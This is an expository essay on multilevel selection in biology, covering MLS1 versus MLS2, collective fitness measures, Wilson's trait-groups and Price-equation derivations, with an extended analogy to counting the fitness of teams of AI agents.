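# Two kinds of multilevel selection and how to count the fitness of AI agent teams

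## What does it take for natural selection to act on groups?

Natural selection is the process by which some variants in a population leave more descendants than others and so become more common. Most textbook examples concern single organisms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) begins with a herd of deer in which the faster animals escape predators more often, leave more offspring on average and pass their speed on, so that average speed rises over generations. Multilevel selection is the theory that the same process can act at several levels at once, on genes inside cells, cells inside bodies, animals inside groups, and the groups themselves. Biologists have argued about the idea for decades, partly over what to count. Counting a deer's offspring is easy, but it is much less clear what to count for a herd. The same difficulty arises for teams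 of AI agents, which engineers build, compare, copy and discard.

### Three conditions that name no level

The usual statement of what selection requires comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles:

1. Individuals in a population vary in form, physiology or behaviour.
2. The different types survive and reproduce at different rates.
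3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations, which is to say that fitness is heritable.

While all three conditions hold, the population evolves. If the fawns of swift deer were no faster than those of slow deer, predators could kill the slow deer every year and each new generation would still start with the same average speed.

Lewontin stressed that these principles assume little. They require a correlation between parent and offspring but do not specify its mechanism, so inheritance could be cultural rather than genetic. They also do not require a struggle over scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are under selection if one divides faster than the other. The things under selection need not be alive. Lewontin cited experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues in which an enzyme copied RNA molecules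 in a test tube, copying errors produced mutants, and mutants that copied faster took over the mixture. With one inhibitor present, the original molecule took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0; without the inhibitor, both doubled every minute.

Lewontin showed that "population" can replace the word "individual" in the principles. They then describe how one population comes to make up a larger share of its species than other populations do. "Species" or "ecological community" can also replace "individual".

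Godfrey-Smith (2007) writes in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* that Lewontin's formulation of the conditions is perhaps the most cited of many, and that their common core is variation, heredity and differences in fitness. A Darwinian population, such as the two bacterial strains in the broth, is any set of things that vary, reproduce at different rates because of that variation, and pass the variation on.

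A member is a lower-level unit, such as a worker bee, and a collective is the higher-level unit that members make up, such as a hive. Much of the literature calls members "particles". The hives in a valley may form a Darwinian population of their own if they differ, the differences affect how well they do, and later hives inherit the differences. "How well they do" still needs a precise definition.

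### The dispute over group selection

Many biologists of the mid-twentieth century assumed that evolution works for the good of the group or the species. In 1962 the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards made this an explicit theory, proposing that animals limit their own numbers through territories and other social behaviour so as not to exhaust their food, because restraint helps a group to survive. Maynard Smith (1964), in *Group Selection and Kin Selection*, examined how far this was likely to be true, and George Williams attacked the theory at length in a 1966 book. Their main objection later became known as "subversion from within". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* explains it with vervet monkeys, which call out when they see a predator and so draw attention to themselves. A group with many callers is safer than a group with few, but within any group a monkey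 that keeps quiet hears the warnings without running the risk, so it leaves more offspring than the callers do. One silent mutant is enough to start a takeover, and because monkeys reproduce and die much faster than groups form and disappear, the takeover will usually finish before the group has lost out to a better one. Williams also argued that most supposed group adaptations benefit the individual directly or benefit its relatives, who carry many of the same genes (kin selection). Lewontin agreed with Williams that the evidence for self-regulation amounted to ecologists' impression that animals were not overcrowded.

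Group selection was out of favour for much of the rest of the century, then returned in a more careful, multilevel form. *Ecology and Evolution in the RNA World* describes a model by the biologist D. S. Wilson in which individuals compete inside small local groups for a generation, then mix and form new groups. Altruists can persist in this model alongside selfish types. Wilson also thought that earlier models were biased against group selection. Maynard Smith's model of mice living in haystacks assumed that a single aggressive gene in a haystack would completely replace the docile gene before the mice dispersed. In ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, Wilson objects that this assumes the worst possible case for docility. Wilson and Wilson (2008), in *Rethinking the Theoretical Foundation of Sociobiology*, accept Williams's point that group adaptations need selection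 between groups, but reject the further claim that such selection is almost always weak. They want biologists to work out the within-group and between-group components case by case. Asher (2025), in *Ronald Fisher and group selection*, recounts how resistance has softened, and Gardner (2015), in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, reports wide agreement among theorists that populations can respond to selection between groups. Much of the remaining argument is over interpretation, partly because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the revived theory and kin selection are usually, and perhaps always, mathematically equivalent.

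### When selection between groups is strong

A simple game from the encyclopedia's entry on altruism illustrates both sides' point with numbers. Organisms meet in pairs, and their offspring inherit their type. Two altruists leave 11 offspring each, and two selfish organisms leave 5 each. In a mixed pair, the selfish organism leaves 20 and the altruist none. The selfish organism therefore does better within every mixed pair, but a pair of altruists leaves the most offspring in total. If half the population is altruistic and pairs form at random, an altruist leaves 5.5 offspring on average and a selfish organism 12.5, so altruism declines. If like always pairs with like, the averages are 11 and 5, so altruism spreads. The organisms behave the same way in both cases, but the pairs differ more from one another when like pairs with like.

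Speed and inheritance matter too. Lewontin argued that selection between populations will usually be slow, because a population typically lasts for many of its members' lifetimes, and that populations pass on their characteristics less faithfully than organisms do. He expected this selection to work best in colonising species, where populations are short-lived and a few founders start each new one. In 1970 he found plenty of theory about selection above the organism but almost no direct evidence, though he considered two cases well documented.

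One example is the myxoma virus, which Australia used against its rabbits. At first it killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. In later years the rabbits became resistant, as ordinary selection among rabbits would lead us to expect. But virus from the wild had also become less deadly to laboratory rabbits, which had not evolved resistance. Each infected rabbit is a collective here, with the virus particles as its members. Inside a rabbit, a mild strain has no advantage over a deadly one. But mosquitoes carry the virus between rabbits and do not bite dead ones, so a strain that kills its host quickly destroys its own collective and loses its chance to start another. Lewontin predicted that a flea able to spread the virus from dead rabbits would prevent the virus from becoming milder.

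The other case is the *t* gene in house mice, where selection acts at three levels. In males with one copy, about 85% of the effective sperm carry the gene, which raises its frequency, but males with two copies are sterile, which lowers it. Because mouse groups are very small, a group sometimes ends up with only sterile males and dies out, which removes more copies of the gene from the species.

People can also select groups. Asher describes an experiment in which the poultry breeder William Muir scored whole groups of hens for egg production and bred from the best groups. Annual production rose by 160% in six generations. Breeding from the best individual layers can lower production, because a hen may lay the most eggs in her flock by bullying the others until they lay fewer. Her own egg count would make her look like a good layer, but the group's total also reflects the others' lower production.

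Collectives sometimes become so tightly organised that biologists treat them as individuals. An evolutionary transition in individuality occurs when formerly independent units become parts of a new reproducing unit, as when single cells gave rise to multicellular organisms. Wilson and Wilson point out that today's organisms are, in that sense, the social groups of an earlier age. Selection on groups is therefore hard to dismiss altogether, even for someone who rejects Wynne-Edwards's account of it.

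### A team of AI agents

An AI agent is a program that uses a trained AI model to decide its next step and then carries out that step, for example by searching the web, editing a file or sending a message to another agent. In *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems*, Zong, Liu and colleagues (2026) write an agent as a pair, *a* = (*m*, *h*). Here *m* is the base model, or "backbone", which is often a large language model, and *h* is the "harness", which is everything around the model, including the prompts that set out its job, the tools it can use and its memory of earlier work. A team is a set of agents together with a structure Π, which covers their roles, lines of communication and division of labour. Two agents with the same base model are still different agents if their harnesses give them different roles or objectives.

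Take a team of three that repairs faults in software. All three agents run on the same base model.

- The planner turns a request into a short list of steps. It can read the project's files but cannot change them.
- The coder follows the list. It can edit files and run commands.
- The reviewer reads the coder's changes and runs the tests. Its prompt instructs it either to approve the work or to return a list of faults.

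The planner writes to the coder, the coder to the reviewer, and the reviewer back to the coder, for at most three rounds. The team configuration is the stored description of the team's roles, prompts, tools, base models and lines of communication. It might be a file a few pages long. Anyone who has the file can copy it, or change one sentence to make a slightly different team.

A run is one execution of a team configuration on a task. Suppose a shop's website rejects valid postcodes. When someone reports the problem, the software starts the three agents. The planner lists the steps, the coder rewrites the faulty check, and the reviewer runs the tests, finds that Irish postcodes still fail and sends the work back. The reviewer approves the second attempt, and the run ends. The repaired code remains, and so may a log of what the agents did and what came back at each step, which Zong and colleagues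 call a trajectory. Unlike a beehive, the team can stop completely and start again a second later, or start a thousand runs at once, because its configuration stays on disk unchanged.

In biological terms, the planner, the coder and the reviewer are members and the team is a collective. Suppose a rival team is identical except that its reviewer reads the changes but never runs the tests. The original team repairs more faults, and the engineers who own both teams notice. They might send it more work, so that its configuration goes from a hundred runs a week to ten thousand. They might copy its reviewer into forty other teams and then delete the original team. Or they might copy the whole configuration and adapt the copies to other jobs. All of these look like success, but counting only one would miss the others, so we have to choose what to count. Biologists face a similar choice with groups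 of organisms, whose fitness they can count in offspring members or in offspring groups. Gardner lists the meaning of "group fitness" among the theory's unresolved difficulties.

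## What are the two ways to count a group's fitness?

Biologists counted the fitness of groups in two ways for years, but nobody compared the two until Damuth and Heisler did in a 1988 paper. Pigliucci (2010), in *Okasha’s evolution and the levels of selection*, credits that paper with introducing the distinction. One count came out of the group selection debate, where biologists usually wanted to explain something that individual animals do, such as calling out when a predator approaches. The other came from the study of species over geological time, where biologists wanted to explain why some kinds of species had multiplied while others had disappeared. The available data differed too. Researchers can count the young of each living monkey they watch. They can't count the offspring of a fossil shell, but they can often estimate when its species appeared and when it died out.

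Damuth and Heisler labelled the two approaches multilevel selection [1] and multilevel selection [2], which most authors now shorten to MLS1 and MLS2. In a study of first-kind selection (MLS1), a biologist asks how membership of a group affects the fitness of individuals. In a study of second-kind selection (MLS2), the biologist asks which groups die out and which found new groups. Damuth and Heisler thought that neither approach represents the whole process, that both are aspects of any case of multilevel selection, and that each suits different questions. They thought the first kind usually fits studies of living populations better, and the second fits selection among species. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, they blamed "needless controversy" on researchers' failure to distinguish these goals. (Pigliucci describes MLS1 and MLS2 as distinct processes, which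 is a stronger claim and a disputed one.)

Both questions can apply to the myxoma virus in Australian rabbits. A biologist could follow the virus particles and ask whether a particle leaves more descendants when the others in its rabbit are mild and so keep the rabbit alive. Or the biologist could follow the infected rabbits and count the new infections each one starts before it dies or recovers.

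### Counting members and counting groups

The philosopher Samir Okasha gave the two measures their usual names in a 2006 book, *Evolution and the Levels of Selection*. A review of it, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Evolution and the Levels of Selection*, gives collective fitness 1 as the average fitness of the members of a collective. Suppose a collective has *n* members, and they leave *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on up to *w*ₙ offspring. Then

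collective fitness 1 = (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ) / *n*

Collective fitness 2 takes no averaging:

collective fitness 2 = the number of offspring collectives that the collective leaves

Suppose groups A and B each have ten animals. The members of group A leave 30 descendants, who all live in one new group. The members of group B leave only 20, but these live in four new groups of five.

| Group | Members | Offspring members | Offspring groups | Collective fitness 1 | Collective fitness 2 |
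|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 30 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 10 | 20 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Group A is fitter by collective fitness 1, but group B is four times as fit as A by collective fitness 2. Both counts are correct, and observing the two groups further in this generation would not settle which did better.

The disagreement comes entirely from the sizes of the new groups. If every offspring member lives in an offspring group, and each of those groups has a single parent group, then

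collective fitness 1 = collective fitness 2 × (average size of the offspring groups / size of the parent group)

For A this is 1 × 30/10 = 3, and for B it is 4 × 5/10 = 2. When offspring groups are the same size as their parents, the fraction is 1 and the two counts are equal. If all offspring groups in a population are half the size of their parents, the counts differ but still rank the parents the same way. The ranking can reverse only when some parents leave relatively larger offspring groups than others, as A does here.

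In an example from Okasha that Gardner repeats, two groups each leave twelve offspring individuals. The first group's offspring form four groups of three, and the second's form three groups of four. The two groups are equally fit if we count offspring individuals, but the first is fitter if we count offspring groups.

Gardner warns that either count can mislead when offspring differ in their prospects. An animal born into a group of five may have a harder life than one born into a group of thirty, and twenty such animals would then be worth less than twenty born into larger groups. Small groups may also be worth less than large ones. A plain count of groups is reasonable if small groups catch up, for example if every group lives in a pond that holds exactly thirty fish. Group B's four groups of five would then soon grow to thirty each, while A's single group would stay the same size. Without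 some such limit, counting groups may overstate B's fitness. Gardner would weight every offspring by its expected long-term genetic contribution. He argues that the two counts then always agree, which bears on whether there are really two processes.

### Average output and total output

Collective fitness 1 is also ambiguous, because it can mean the average or the total output of a group's members. A and B start at the same size, so they rank in the same order either way. If a third group, C, has 40 members that leave 80 descendants, A still has the highest average, because C's members leave an average of two, the same as B's. But C has the highest total, with more descendants than A and B combined.

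The first count is sometimes defined as the average fitness of a group's members and sometimes as their total fitness. The Notre Dame review uses the average. Gardner's equation for selection between groups does too, but when Gardner discusses Okasha's example of the twelve offspring, collective fitness 1 is the number of daughter individuals, which is a total. If the parent groups are the same size, the choice doesn't affect which group is fittest, because the total is the average multiplied by the same number for every group. If the groups differ in size, the choice can change which one is fittest.

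The average is the better guide to what is spreading. The three groups start with 60 members and leave 130 descendants, or about 2.2 per member. Group C starts with 67% of the members but ends with 62% of the descendants, so its share has fallen. Its total is high mainly because it was large to begin with. Group A's share rises from 17% to 23%, so if its members carry a heritable trait that the others lack, that trait is becoming more common. The total is useful for showing where most of the next generation came from. The average for the whole population must also be weighted by group size. The plain mean of the group averages (3, 2 and 2) is about 2.3, which is too high because it gives the ten animals in A as much weight as the forty in C.

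A group's average can be high even if living in the group did not help its members. Pigliucci repeats an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober in which taller organisms are fitter than shorter ones, whatever group they live in. To add numbers to the example, suppose that tall animals leave three offspring each and short ones leave one. By chance, one group has eight tall members and two short ones, and another has two tall and eight short. Collective fitness 1 is 2.6 in the mostly tall group and 1.4 in the other, but moving an animal from one group to the other would not change how many offspring it leaves.

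Heisler and Damuth had a method for separating the two possibilities, which they had brought over from the social sciences in 1987. Contextual analysis treats the group as part of each individual's surroundings and fits an equation of the form

*w* = *β*₁*z* + *β*₂*Z* + *e*

where *w* is an individual's fitness, *z* is its own trait, *Z* is the corresponding trait of its group and *e* is whatever the other terms leave unexplained. In the example of the tall animals, *β*₂ is zero: once we know an animal's own height, the average height of its group tells us nothing more about its offspring. For the vervet monkeys' alarm calls, we would expect *β*₁ to be negative (the risk to the caller) and *β*₂ to be positive (the safety of living among callers). Pigliucci adds a reasonable caution, which is that an equation of this type summarises correlations and can miss a cause that nobody measured. If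 the groups with many callers also happened to live where predators were scarce, *β*₂ would be positive even if the calls did nothing.

### Altruism in groups that dissolve

Altruism in temporary groups, as in D. S. Wilson's model of small local groups, is the standard case for collective fitness 1. The model appears in Wilson (1976), *A Theory of Group Selection*, a thesis built around a paper from the previous year. Wilson observed that most organisms spend much of their lives in a small area and move widely only during a short dispersal stage. A caterpillar lives on one or a few plants, but as a butterfly it crosses whole fields. The insect therefore mates within a large population but feeds, competes and gets eaten within a much smaller one, which Wilson called a trait-group.

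Wilson illustrated the process with two trait-groups and a warning call. Callers make up 75% of one group and 25% of the other, so they are half of the population. Predators then kill a larger share of the callers than of the silent animals in each group, and callers fall to about 66% of the first group and 20% of the second. But the first group loses fewer animals overall, so it supplies most of the survivors. For example, Wilson's percentages would fit 15 survivors from the first group, including 10 callers, and 5 from the second, including 1 caller. Callers would then be 11 of the 20 survivors, or 55%, even though their share fell in both groups.

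In the model, all the animals then leave their groups, each has one offspring, and the population settles into new groups that average 55% callers. This cycle repeats, and the silent type eventually disappears. If the groups stayed apart instead, the silent animals would soon take over each of them.

How far this can go depends on how unevenly the callers are spread. Let a caller change its own fitness by *d* and the fitness of every other animal in its group by *r*. For a warning call *r* is positive, and *d* may well be negative. Let *K* be the number of callers in the average caller's group, including the caller itself, minus the number in the average silent animal's group. Wilson's condition for calling to spread then comes down to

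*d* + (*K* − 1)*r* > 0

The 1 is there because a caller gets no benefit from its own warning. Three cases show what the condition amounts to:

- If every group has the same mix of types, *K* is 0 and the condition is *d* > *r*. Calling has to help the caller more than it helps each of its neighbours. This is ordinary individual selection.
- If animals settle at random, *K* is 1 on average and the condition is *d* > 0. Calling has to do the caller some good, but it may do the neighbours more good.
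- If callers live only with callers, in groups of *N*, then *K* is *N* and the condition is *d* + (*N* − 1)*r* > 0. Calling spreads whenever the group gains overall, even at a heavy cost to the caller.

Real populations will mostly fall between these extremes. Wilson considered insects whose females arrive at a site at random but lay their eggs in batches. With ten eggs to a batch, *K* rises to 10, and a larva's helpful behaviour can spread even if the larva loses nearly nine times as much fitness as any one neighbour gains.

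Jones, Meynell and colleagues (2023), in *The role of the ecological scaffold in the origin and maintenance*, describe the limit of random regrouping using weak and strong altruism. Altruism is strong if an individual would lose fitness by becoming an altruist, and weak otherwise. Pooling the animals and redistributing them at random leaves only chance differences between groups, so it can support weak altruism but not strong. Strong altruism needs a process that brings altruists together more often than chance would, such as those batches of eggs.

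Wilson's argument depends on how many individuals of each type come out of each group, which is what collective fitness 1 measures. It doesn't involve the number of groups that a group founds. Pigliucci notes that Okasha's terms make sense of the model in this way: altruists do worse within their groups, but a group with many altruists can leave more individuals.

### Species that split

In selection among species, each species is a collective and its organisms are the members. Stanley (1975), in *A theory of evolution above the species level*, argued that natural selection within established species works too slowly to explain the large features of evolution, and that the direction of large-scale change depends on which species multiply. On this account, variation arises largely at random when one species splits into two. Selection then favours species that split often or last a long time,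 because both kinds tend to leave many daughter species.

Collective fitness 1 would give the wrong answer here. Suppose one beetle species doubles its numbers without splitting, while another splits into ten species that together contain no more beetles than before. The first species has done better if we count beetles. But a biologist who wants to know why there are so many species of the second type needs to count species, and by that measure the second has done better.

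The trait that helps a species may belong to the species as a whole. Pigliucci mentions the palaeontologist David Jablonski's work on molluscs of the late Cretaceous, some of which seem to have become more common because of traits such as the size of a species' geographic range. Jablonski (2017), in *Approaches to Macroevolution*, uses "species selection" in the strict sense only for cases like this. When a trait of single organisms, such as body size, drives the rates at which species arise and die out, he calls the process effect macroevolution. Damuth and Heisler were more permissive, holding that second-kind selection can explain evolutionary change without any special group-level property. They and Jablonski disagree about what explains the number of daughter species, but the number is the same either way.

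Plants of the nightshade family show why a count of new species also has to take account of lost ones. Many nightshades reject their own pollen and so can only breed with other plants. Flowering plants often lose this ability and begin to fertilise themselves, so we might expect plants that reject their own pollen to become steadily rarer. Goldberg, Kohn and colleagues, in *Species selection maintains self-incompatibility*, concluded that selection among species maintains the trait. According to *The Tree of Sex consortium*, nightshades that can fertilise themselves split into new species at a higher rate, but they go extinct at a much higher rate still. The species that must cross with others therefore have higher net diversification, which is the rate of splitting minus the rate of extinction. Zenil Ferguson (2019), however, considers the breeding system unlikely to be the only trait that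 determines how these lineages diversify, and examines it alongside the number of chromosome sets and other, unobserved factors.

### Whether groups need parents

The two kinds of selection have different requirements. For the first kind, individuals have to inherit the trait, groups have to differ in composition, and a group's composition has to affect how many offspring its members leave. The groups don't need parent groups. In Wilson's model, a new group of twenty animals might draw its members from fifteen old groups, and none of the fifteen has to be identified as its parent.

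Second-kind selection requires a line of descent between groups. Lewontin's three conditions have to hold for the groups themselves, so a biologist checking them has to know which group came from which. This is usually easy for species, because a new species normally branches off from a single older one. It is harder for other collectives, and for AI agent teams even what counts as a new team is debatable.

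This makes it somewhat harder to defend Damuth and Heisler's view that both kinds are aspects of every case. In Wilson's model the second kind is present only in a trivial sense, since all the groups dissolve at the same time and none of them founds another. Suppose the fifty descendants of groups A and B mix and settle at random into five new groups of ten, instead of staying in separate family groups. Collective fitness 1 is still 3 for A and 2 for B. Collective fitness 2 no longer has an obvious value, because each new group contains, on average, six descendants of A and four of B. We could give A six tenths of the credit for each new group and B four tenths, but the resulting totals of three groups for A and two for B would just be the count of individuals in units of ten. And because all five groups are roughly the same blend, none of them resembles A more than the others do, so even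 a large difference in fitness between A and B would give selection among the new groups nothing to act on.

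## Are these two processes or two descriptions of one?

Group A left more animals than group B, but B left more groups. Perhaps there were two selection processes, one favouring A's animals and the other favouring B's groups, in which case both results can be correct. Or perhaps there was only one process and each count recorded part of it. Then a disagreement between the counts means that at least one of them is incomplete.

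### Does the difference lie in nature or in the question?

In his 2006 book, Okasha thinks the two kinds of multilevel selection are distinct causal processes, each of which either occurs in a population or does not. Physicalism, which in this debate means the assumption that whatever happens to a group depends on its members, seems to leave no room for selection among groups to operate independently of selection among their members. Okasha's answer, as Bourrat explains in *A coarse-graining account of individuality* (2023), is that how many offspring groups a group produces must depend on some properties of its members, but those properties need not be the members' fitnesses.

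Suppose that cells grow in clumps, and that every clump grows to sixteen cells and then breaks up. Clumps of sticky cells break into two clumps of eight, and clumps of loose cells break into four clumps of four. Stickiness is a property of single cells, but it doesn't affect the number of cells, which is sixteen either way. A loose clump still leaves twice as many offspring clumps as a sticky one, so selection among clumps would favour looseness even though no cell had out-reproduced any other.

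Waters (2010) draws the opposite lesson from Okasha's book in *Okasha's Unintended Argument for Toolbox Theorizing*. Okasha first claims that a single formula, the Price equation, captures what is fundamental to all selection. At critical points, however, he weighs the advantages and disadvantages of different approaches, and sometimes favors the first kind of selection and sometimes the second. Waters adds that the Price equation is a family of equations that divide up the causes of change in different ways, none of them uniquely correct. He concludes that evolutionary theory is a toolbox. On this view, a biologist can count monkeys to explain alarm calls and species to explain the number of species, without having to say which process is really occurring.

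In *Reply to Sober and Waters* (2010), Okasha agreed with many of his critics' points but maintained that the difference is factual. He allowed that our interests may determine which process we study. This reply is fair but incomplete. A doctor can choose to study the heart or the lungs without making the difference between them a convention. But hearts and lungs can fail separately, and Okasha's position requires the two kinds of selection to be separable in a similar way.

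*Beyond formal equivalence* (Martins and Nomura, 2026), a review of 94 studies of models of group and multilevel selection, gives some indirect evidence on Waters's view. Martins and Nomura could classify 81 of the studies by both the question asked and the kind of selection. Of these, 36 dealt with the first kind, 36 with the second and 9 with a mixture. Studies of which entity selection acts on split evenly between the two kinds, 25 to 25, as did studies of which level has adaptations, 9 to 9. If the question decided which kind a study dealt with, we might have expected a less even split. This is only weak evidence against Waters, because the categories of question are broad and do not separate explaining a trait of individuals from explaining the number of groups, and one person did all the coding.

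### Weighting offspring by their future

Gardner aimed to eliminate the distinction by weighting offspring by their reproductive value, meaning their long-term genetic contribution. He calculates this value as if the genes under study had no effect. Otherwise, a gene with no effect that happened to be common among well-placed individuals would seem to be spreading by selection, when it was spreading only because its carriers were well placed.

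The reproductive value of a group is the sum of its members' reproductive values, so the total value of a parent group's offspring is the same whether we add it up by individual or by group. The table shows this for groups A and B, using the example of fish whose new groups each live in a pond. If every pond soon fills up to thirty fish, all new groups contribute equally to the future. If ponds have no limit and fish breed equally well in all of them, all fish contribute equally.

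| | Ponds fill to 30 fish | Ponds have no limit |
|---|---|---|
| Value of each offspring of A | 1/30 | 1 |
| Value of each offspring of B | 1/5 | 1 |
| Value of A's one new group | 1 | 30 |
| Value of each of B's four new groups | 1 | 5 |
| Total for A, counted either way | 1 | 30 |
| Total for B, counted either way | 4 | 20 |

B wins if ponds fill up and A wins otherwise, but within each environment the two ways of adding give the same result. The plain counts differed because one assigned equal value to every fish and the other to every group.

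This agreement requires us to know a good deal about the future. Gardner also found a difficulty in describing selection on whole groups. An insect colony contains queens and workers, males and females, young and old, and these classes differ in value for reasons unrelated to their genes. He therefore has to calculate selection separately for each class, and in many cases there may be no meaningful relation between trait and fitness for the colony as a whole. The biologist Goodnight published a commentary calling the theory flawed in several respects. Gardner defended it, including its treatment of the two counts, in *More on the genetical theory of multilevel selection*. Goodnight prefers contextual analysis for dividing selection between levels, but how to divide selection is a separate question from whether a group's value is the sum of its members' values.

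### Counting over the same period

Members usually reproduce faster than groups, so researchers naturally track them for less time. Bourrat (2015) argues in *Levels, Time and Fitness in Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* that this habit makes one process look like two. Conditions change over time, so fitnesses measured over different periods are also measured in different environments.

An example with invented numbers can show the effect in the myxoma virus. A deadly strain and a mild strain each start with 1,000 particles in a separate rabbit. The deadly strain multiplies faster but soon kills its rabbit. By day 30, the first two rabbits have died or recovered, and each rabbit they infected carries about 500,000 particles.

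| | Deadly strain | Mild strain |
|---|---|---|
| Particles on day 5 | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| New rabbits infected by day 30 | 1 | 3 |
| Particles on day 30 | 500,000 | 1,500,000 |

If we count both particles and infected rabbits on day 30, the mild strain is three times as fit as the deadly one by either count. If we count the particles on day 5 instead, the deadly strain is five times as fit as the mild one among particles but still a third as fit among infected rabbits, so selection appears to act in opposite directions at the two levels.

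The same reply answers the clump example. When the clumps break up, sticky and loose cells have done equally well. If we wait until every new clump has grown back to sixteen cells, the two sticky clumps contain 32 cells and the four loose clumps contain 64. The loose cells have then left twice as many descendants, the same advantage the loose clumps had. Stickiness affected the cells' fitness, but the effect took a full cycle to appear.

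Bourrat, in *Levels of Selection Are Artefacts of Different Fitness Temporal Measures*, goes further and concludes that selection of collectives is a by-product of selection of individuals. This doesn't follow from the fact that the counts agree. The mild particles have more descendants by day 30 because their rabbit survived to infect others, so what happened to the rabbit explains the number of particles at least as well as the reverse. If there is only one process, it is hard to see why the description in terms of individuals should take priority.

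### Two forms of the Price equation

Bourrat's later view is more even-handed. Bourrat holds that once both fitnesses refer to the same environment, at equilibrium, we can always convert one into the other. The Price equation shows what the conversion involves. In the form that *The Price Equation Program* gives, it is

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)

The left side is the change in the average value of a trait *z* from one generation to the next. On the right, *w* is relative fitness, a parent's number of offspring divided by the average number. Cov(*w*, *z*) is the covariance of fitness and trait, which is positive if parents with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. E is an average, and Δ*z* is the difference in *z* between a parent and its offspring, so the last term allows for imperfect inheritance.

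For groups of equal size whose members breed true, the MLS1 form is

Δ₁ = Cov(*W*₁, *Z*) + E(cov(*w*, *z*))

- Δ₁ is the change in the average trait of all members.
- *z* is a member's trait and *w* is its relative fitness.
- *Z* is the average of *z* in a group, and *W*₁ is the average of *w*. *W*₁ is thus collective fitness 1 relative to the population's average.
- Cov compares groups with one another, while cov, with a small c, compares the members of a single group. E averages over the groups.

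Biologists often read Cov(*W*₁, *Z*) as selection between groups and the other term as selection within them. *Emergent multilevel selection in a simple spatial model* applies this division to simulated colonies that include altruists. Selection within colonies tended to reduce altruism, so altruism could be maintained only if selection among colonies favoured it. The researchers also applied an MLS2 equation to the same simulation.

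The MLS2 form is

Δ₂ = Cov(*W*₂, *Z*) + E(*W*₂*D*)

- Δ₂ is the change in the average trait of groups, with every group counting equally.
- *W*₂ is the number of offspring groups that a group leaves, divided by the average number.
- *D* is the average trait of a group's offspring groups minus the group's own trait.

Here *D* includes the effects of everything that happens inside a group. For example, if selfish members outbreed altruists, the offspring groups will contain fewer altruists than the parent group did, and *D* measures only that difference.

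Suppose all ten fish in group A have striped fins (*z* = 1) and all ten in group B have plain fins (*z* = 0). Nothing can change within either group, so only the Cov terms matter. A's fish leave three offspring each and B's leave two, so *W*₁ is 1.2 for A and 0.8 for B. The covariance is the average of *W*₁ × *Z* minus the product of the two averages, or 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, which matches the rise in striped fish from 50% of all fish to 60%. Group A produces one new group and B produces four, so *W*₂ is 0.4 for A and 1.6 for B, and the covariance is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. Striped groups have therefore fallen from 50% of all groups to 20%, even though striped fins have become more common among fish.

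### How the MLS2 form contains the MLS1 form

Bourrat derives the MLS1 equation from the MLS2 equation. The argument has four steps if we measure every fitness against the average for the whole population.

1. A group consists entirely of its members, so facts about them and their surroundings must fix how many groups it leaves. There is a map from members to collective fitness 2, even if nobody knows it.
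2. Given the map, we can credit each member with a share of its group's success. Call the credit *u*, scaled so that its average within a group equals *W*₂.
3. Let *e* be the difference between this credit and the member's fitness as we first measured it, so that *u* = *w* + *e*. Averaging over the group gives *W*₂ = *W*₁ + *M*, where *M* is the group's average of *e*.
4. Because members breed true, offspring groups can differ on average from their parent group only if some of its members earned more credit than others. *W*₂*D* is therefore equal to cov(*u*, *z*), which is cov(*w*, *z*) + cov(*e*, *z*).

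Putting these into the MLS2 equation gives

Δ₂ = Cov(*W*₁, *Z*) + E(cov(*w*, *z*)) + Cov(*M*, *Z*) + E(cov(*e*, *z*))

The first two terms on the right are the whole MLS1 equation. The other two appear only because the two counts measured fitness differently, between groups in one case and within groups in the other.

For the fish, each offspring of A makes up a thirtieth of a group, so a fish in A produces 3/30, or 0.1, of a group, and a fish in B produces 2/5, or 0.4. Dividing by the average of 0.25 gives *u* = 0.4 in A and 1.6 in B, so *M* is −0.8 in A and +0.8 in B. Cov(*M*, *Z*) is then −0.4, and 0.1 − 0.4 gives the −0.3 we found by counting groups.

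Bourrat treats the −0.4 as measurement error. This is a good description if the ponds fill up. Once all five groups have thirty fish, 30 of the 150 fish are striped, or 20%, matching the count of groups, so the early count of fish was premature. If the ponds have no limit, striped fish stay at 60%, and the count of groups was misleading. Bourrat's argument works whichever count we regard as inaccurate.

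We can also derive the MLS2 equation from the MLS1 equation by replacing *w* with *u* and combining whatever happens inside each group. So neither equation is superior when both start from the same information. The MLS1 form can be more informative in one respect, because it can be extended to separate selection among members from members' failure to breed true, two effects that *D* combines.

The algebra doesn't prove that there is only one process, because we can define *e* as the difference between any two sets of numbers. The argument depends on whether *e* is really an error that would disappear if we measured fitness properly. For that, Bourrat needs fitness to mean long-term success, and he needs both counts to cover the same period and environment. Comparing a clump's success in a lake with the growth of its cells in a dish would not help. He also assumes that collectives have a finite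 size and consist wholly of their members. Shared members, for instance, would complicate the second assumption. If collectives don't consist wholly of their members, the two counts can differ, but Bourrat thinks this is unsurprising because they then concern partly different things.

### Groups that shrink for ever

Without finite size, the two counts could disagree permanently. In Bourrat's example, type A doubles its number of groups and triples its total number of members every generation, while type B triples its groups and doubles its members. Both types breed true. The table shows how each type grows from one group of 100 members.

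| Generation | A: groups | A: members | A: average size | B: groups | B: members | B: average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 2 | 300 | 150 | 3 | 200 | 67 |
| 5 | 32 | 24,300 | 759 | 243 | 3,200 | 13 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 53,144,100 | 12,975 | 531,441 | 409,600 | 0.8 |

After five generations A has 243 times its original number of members and B has 243 times its original number of groups. Waiting longer widens the gap, so matching the periods doesn't help. If this could continue, there would be no single answer to which type was fitter, and Okasha would be right that the two fitnesses are independent.

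It can't continue, because after twelve generations B's groups would average fewer than one member each. Well before then, B's groups would have to split less often or its members would have to multiply faster. A has the opposite problem, since its groups would have to grow without limit.

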